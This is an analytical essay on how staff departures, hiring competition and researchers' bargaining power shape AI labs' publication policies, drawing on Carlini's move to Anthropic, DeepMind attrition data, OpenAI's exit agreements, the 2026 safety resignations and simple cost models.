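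Some employees at Meta and OpenAI seem to have been more worried about losing their jobs than the company was about losing them. Sattizahn recalls that colleagues on a project for religious users thought they could lose their jobs if they didn't quickly build something that increased activity on Facebook. OpenAI fired the researchers even though rival labs wanted their skills. Researchers with scarce skills have a good chance of finding another job, but a company may still block an unwelcome finding if it would rather lose the author than see the finding published.

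## Whether departures and hiring change a lab's publication policy

Competition for researchers can keep a lab publishing openly only if some researchers would leave, or refuse to join, because of its publication rules, and if the lab would change those rules to avoid losing them. People change labs for many reasons and rarely explain them in public. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool AI models or extract data from them, has explained his publicly.

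### Nicholas Carlini's move to Anthropic

Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018, soon after finishing a doctorate, and considered it by far the best place to do open research. He left for Anthropic in March 2025, after Brain had become part of DeepMind.

Carlini (2025) writes in *Career Update* that DeepMind's leaders did not share two of his beliefs about publication. He believed that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be "open by default", because the field has much to learn and little time, and that papers should tell scientists what is true, without the "puff" of a press release or the hedging of a legal document. Getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years. His papers kept appearing only because he was willing to "force my way through", whatever the rules said, so an outsider could not have detected the problem by counting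 them.

Carlini wrote this a month before the Financial Times reported DeepMind's stricter rules, so the press coverage can't have shaped his account. But he kept the details of his complaints private, and we don't know which papers they concerned.

Publication was the main reason he left, but it mattered less in his choice of where to go. He also considered starting a security nonprofit, which several funders were interested in supporting, and briefly considered a university post. Either would probably have given him more freedom to publish than any company. He chose Anthropic mainly because he could influence the design of advanced models before their release. He also thought he was better at technical work than at advising others. He committed for only a year and could easily leave if the job went badly.

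According to Carlini, Anthropic thinks training the best models and designing products "isn't research, and so it's not published". It treats safety as research, because everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. He based this on more than 20 hours of conversation with Anthropic staff, from the co-founders to junior researchers. He admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and didn't know whether anyone else could get the same assurances.

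A lab can save money by making exceptions for researchers who would otherwise leave. Suppose it has 20 safety researchers who each write one paper a year, and publishing each paper would cost the lab $100,000 in leaked information and embarrassment. Two of them would leave if the lab blocked their papers, and replacing each would cost $1 million. The other 18 would stay anyway. Publishing all 20 papers would cost $2 million, as much as replacing the two researchers, while publishing only those two researchers' papers would cost $200,000. The lab therefore does best to promise those two the freedom to publish and keep strict rules for everyone else. Competition would then help the researchers with the best outside offers, who would have less reason to fight for their colleagues' freedom to publish.

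### Departures from Google DeepMind

Zeki's data cover a much larger group. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's was 22. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and Zeki suspects the rules contributed to it.

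The ratio can fall even if no more people leave. A lab that loses 50 researchers a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 600 and a ratio of 2 if it hires 100. To estimate the share of staff who leave, we can divide a lab's annual growth by its ratio minus one:

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Implied share leaving each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 27% | 27% |
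| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 7% |

These estimates are rough because the ratios and growth rates cover different periods. If DeepMind has grown more slowly recently, its true figure is lower. Anthropic's rapid growth explains much of the gap between the two labs' ratios, though Anthropic also seems to lose a smaller share of its staff. If both labs lost 10% of their staff a year, Anthropic's ratio would still be about 16 and DeepMind's about 4.

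DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Stricter publication rules could have put recruits off, but Anthropic and the French company Mistral were expanding in the region and would have taken some of DeepMind's share whatever its rules.

If DeepMind's embargo on strategic generative AI papers drove people away, the losses should be worst among specialists in language models. The data partly fit this. Over the past year, 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind specialised in language models and related systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind gained in robotics and in machine learning for science. Nolan describes the language-model figures as a net loss, but if two people join for each one who leaves, DeepMind still hired about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it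 lost. Rivals are also keenest to hire these specialists, so the same pattern could appear even if publication rules had no effect.

The team behind AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, fits the explanation less well. Its main paper has 29 authors, 13 of whom have left, though they worked in biology rather than on chatbots. DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors during the preceding year, some to Gemini. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and then Google asked them to build products. Scientists who dislike that change may publish less and leave, even if nobody blocks their papers.

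### Money, morale and computing power

The five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan blamed the departures on large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. The suggestion about publication rules came from Zeki.

Nolan (2026) adds in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and one engineer had long been working 60-hour weeks. Limited access to computing power was another cause. According to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026), Google's researchers had to queue for the company's own chips while it sold capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic.

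Where researchers went also suggests that few were looking for openness in general. Of those who left DeepMind over the year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, all of which keep valuable training methods secret. A safety researcher might publish more at Anthropic, as Carlini hoped to. But Alexander Pritzel, who moved there in the summer of 2026, had worked on pretraining at Google, and Anthropic generally doesn't publish pretraining research.

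Google tried to keep people by paying them more. An engineer told Nolan that Google gave some staff large retention and equity bonuses, and had also raised pay when Meta was making aggressive offers. Nolan mentions no change to Google's publication rules. If most people were leaving for money, shares or computing power, looser rules would have done little to keep them.

Google had good reason to try hard. Its parent company, Alphabet, lost more than $245 billion in market value when its share price fell by about 6%, which The Next Web attributes to John Jumper's departure. No single researcher is likely to be worth that much, and investors may have taken the news as a sign of wider trouble. But even a thousandth of the loss would be $245 million, far more than it would cost to publish any paper in the earlier examples. A lab that feared losing such a person over a paper would almost certainly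 publish it.

### The bargaining power of AI workers

In 2019, when Demis Hassabis was running DeepMind, he said that AI researchers should "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose work they disagreed with. He said that each researcher had a lot of power because researchers were in short supply.

Belfield (2020) uses the remark to introduce a study of that power, *Activism by the AI Community*. Each side in a dispute has bargaining power if it can hurt the other by failing to agree and can bear its own losses. Employees can stay and argue for change, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice", or quit, which he called "exit". Employers are more likely to listen to people who could easily quit.

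Belfield thought AI workers were in a strong position because companies couldn't easily replace them and demand for their skills exceeded supply. The largest technology companies also sold to consumers, who might react to a scandal. Many AI workers were willing to leave on principle. In a small British survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Their main weaknesses were a lack of unions and the non-disclosure agreements that limited what they could say even after leaving.

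Belfield's best example is Project Maven, a contract in which Google supplied AI to the US Department of Defense. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April 2018, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment, which helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff.

Protests over a paper are harder to organise than protests over a weapons contract. Thousands of people can read about a contract and object to it, but a blocked paper directly affects only its authors, who may not be free to describe it. "Stochastic Parrots" did provoke a large protest, partly because one of its authors lost her job, but Google didn't change its position.

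Employees may have lost some of their power even over weapons policy. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and in April 2026 it let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned in June after months of internal lobbying that he said had failed. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed similar deals, so employees who objected had few other large labs to go to. If every lab has similar publication rules, a threat to leave over those rules is weak for the same reason.

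Belfield expected universities to train more AI specialists, which would weaken AI workers' position unless demand grew as fast. More recently, Obsolete published an argument that these workers are close to the height of their power because they are building systems that could replace them. If so, researchers who want better publication rules should ask for them soon.

DeepMind employees in London began a campaign for union recognition in May 2026, mainly because of the Pentagon deal. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, a British conciliation service. A recognised union could seek a publication policy for all its members, and the company would find it harder to replace that policy with private promises to a few prominent researchers.

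### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI gave way to pressure over what former employees could say. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the company's agreements for departing employees forbade them from ever criticising it, according to Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024*. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI policy and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign.

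OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within days. The company dropped the clause from its standard exit papers, released most former employees from it and promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. However, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, notes that as of July 2025 OpenAI could still forbid former employees to sell their shares. This may make them hesitate to criticise the company.

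Staff pressure probably helped, but so did the bad publicity and doubts about whether the agreements were legal. OpenAI also had little to lose, since dropping the clause revealed nothing to rivals about its models. The clause threatened everyone who held shares, not just researchers, so removing it pleased far more people than releasing a paper would. Google made a similar but smaller concession in 2026, when it dropped its own lifelong clause for new recruits.

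The concession did not loosen OpenAI's publication review. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI, so he may not have known the latest rules.

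Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons for resigning in October 2024. His resignation supports the claim that safety researchers leave over such limits, but OpenAI then closed the team, according to The Next Web.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His complaint was about the race, and Anthropic publishes little about pretraining, the field he worked in.

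Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. That makes him more credible, but it also shows how much an employee can lose by resigning.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for reasons more directly related to publication. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that a company could lose control of its AI without the public ever knowing. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving and to report accidents and near misses. He was about to join METR, which depends on the labs for access and has had to accept redactions, so he may see less confidential evidence there than he did at Anthropic.

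David Robinson, who led the work on OpenAI's safety reports and helped draft its framework for dealing with dangerous capabilities, was publicly reported to have resigned in October. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes his view that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge, though advanced AI needs the kind of precautions used in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Reuters doesn't list publication rules among his reasons for resigning. California law requires OpenAI to keep issuing safety reports, so his departure could affect their quality but not whether they appear.

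On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped create modern AI, published an open letter that told researchers at the leading labs to leave if they truly prioritise safety (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of shipping the next model. He conceded that lab staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also had jobs to fill at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safe AI. It had just received more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, but he wrote that it lacked time and people.

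Bengio's letter could make labs compete harder for safety staff, since a nonprofit with no shareholders might offer those staff more freedom to publish. But he was asking people to leave because of the race, and a lab can't answer that complaint by releasing more papers. Сизов (2026) recounts in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* that after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei set out a plan for developing AI more carefully. The plan responded to Coxon's concern about speed.

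### The staff who remain

Departures can make a lab more secretive, because the people who care most about publishing are likely to leave first. Suppose three of a lab's ten researchers each value publication at $150,000 a year and the other seven at $10,000. Allowing publication saves the lab $520,000 a year. If the three leave and the lab replaces them with people who value it at $10,000, the saving falls to $100,000. The ordinary safety paper in the earlier example, which had a leakage cost of $100,000, would then only break even. The lab would therefore have less reason to change the rules that drove the three researchers away.

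When researchers leave, their colleagues may also lose the leaders who argued for them. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024 after both of its leaders left, The Next Web reports, and disbanded a successor, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. By August 2026, Mission Alignment's former leader, the head of safety systems and the head of ethics had all left, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). OpenAI moved some safety staff to other teams and may have continued their work, but a researcher with a blocked paper had fewer senior people to turn to.

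High turnover could also change what staff consider normal. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Robinson's essay, which says he was "among the longest-tenured employees" after three and a half years at OpenAI. He must have joined around the time OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4, so most of its current staff have never worked there under the more open policy of its early years. Rapid hiring would have this effect even if nobody had resigned in protest.

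But a resignation can also encourage colleagues to speak. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, saw this support from important staff as the main difference from earlier resignations. BetaKit's *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government that summer to pace AI development. Researchers could organise in the same way over publication, though these campaigns were about the speed of AI development.

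Others seem to have given up on changing how their employers behave. Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. People who think this way may not spend months arguing with a reviewer over a paper.

The writer Scott Alexander thinks safety staff should generally stay at their labs. In *Against SURA* (2026), he argues that if nobody can stop the race, the companies that care most about safety should be as far ahead as possible and have the best possible safety teams, so that they can use their lead for safety research at the critical moment. Vitalik Buterin replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is effectively the plan of people who openly want their own side to dominate. A lab that followed Alexander's plan would have a reason to keep its training methods secret, since publishing them would shorten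 its lead, but it could still share safety research.

Junior researchers have much less bargaining power than stars like Carlini, because many of them compete for a few jobs. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, describes people applying to safety fellowships mainly because they hope to get a job at a lab, and junior safety researchers being cautious about criticising the labs. A lab can discourage some unwelcome papers without reviewing them, because the people who would write them want to work there.

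### Labs that have become more open

Apple is the clearest example of a company that loosened its publication rules to help it hire. When it began letting researchers publish in 2016, it was trying to catch up in AI, so it probably had less to lose from publishing than a leading lab does now. There is also little evidence that a wave of resignations forced the change.

Meta also became more open in August 2026 after losing many researchers, but Mark Zuckerberg explained the change in terms of competition between countries. OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining figures a few months after the resignations began. Public concern about the race, which Coxon and Benton had helped to raise, may have encouraged the two companies. But their leaders chose which figures to release, and their researchers gained no general right to publish.

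Hiring could still lead to more safety papers without any lab changing its rules. Suppose an open lab and a closed one each have 50 safety researchers, and each researcher finishes one project a year. The open lab publishes 80% of its projects and the closed lab 20%, for a total of 50 papers. If 20 researchers move from the closed lab to the open one, the total rises to 62. But the closed lab then publishes six papers instead of ten, so the public learns even less about its models.
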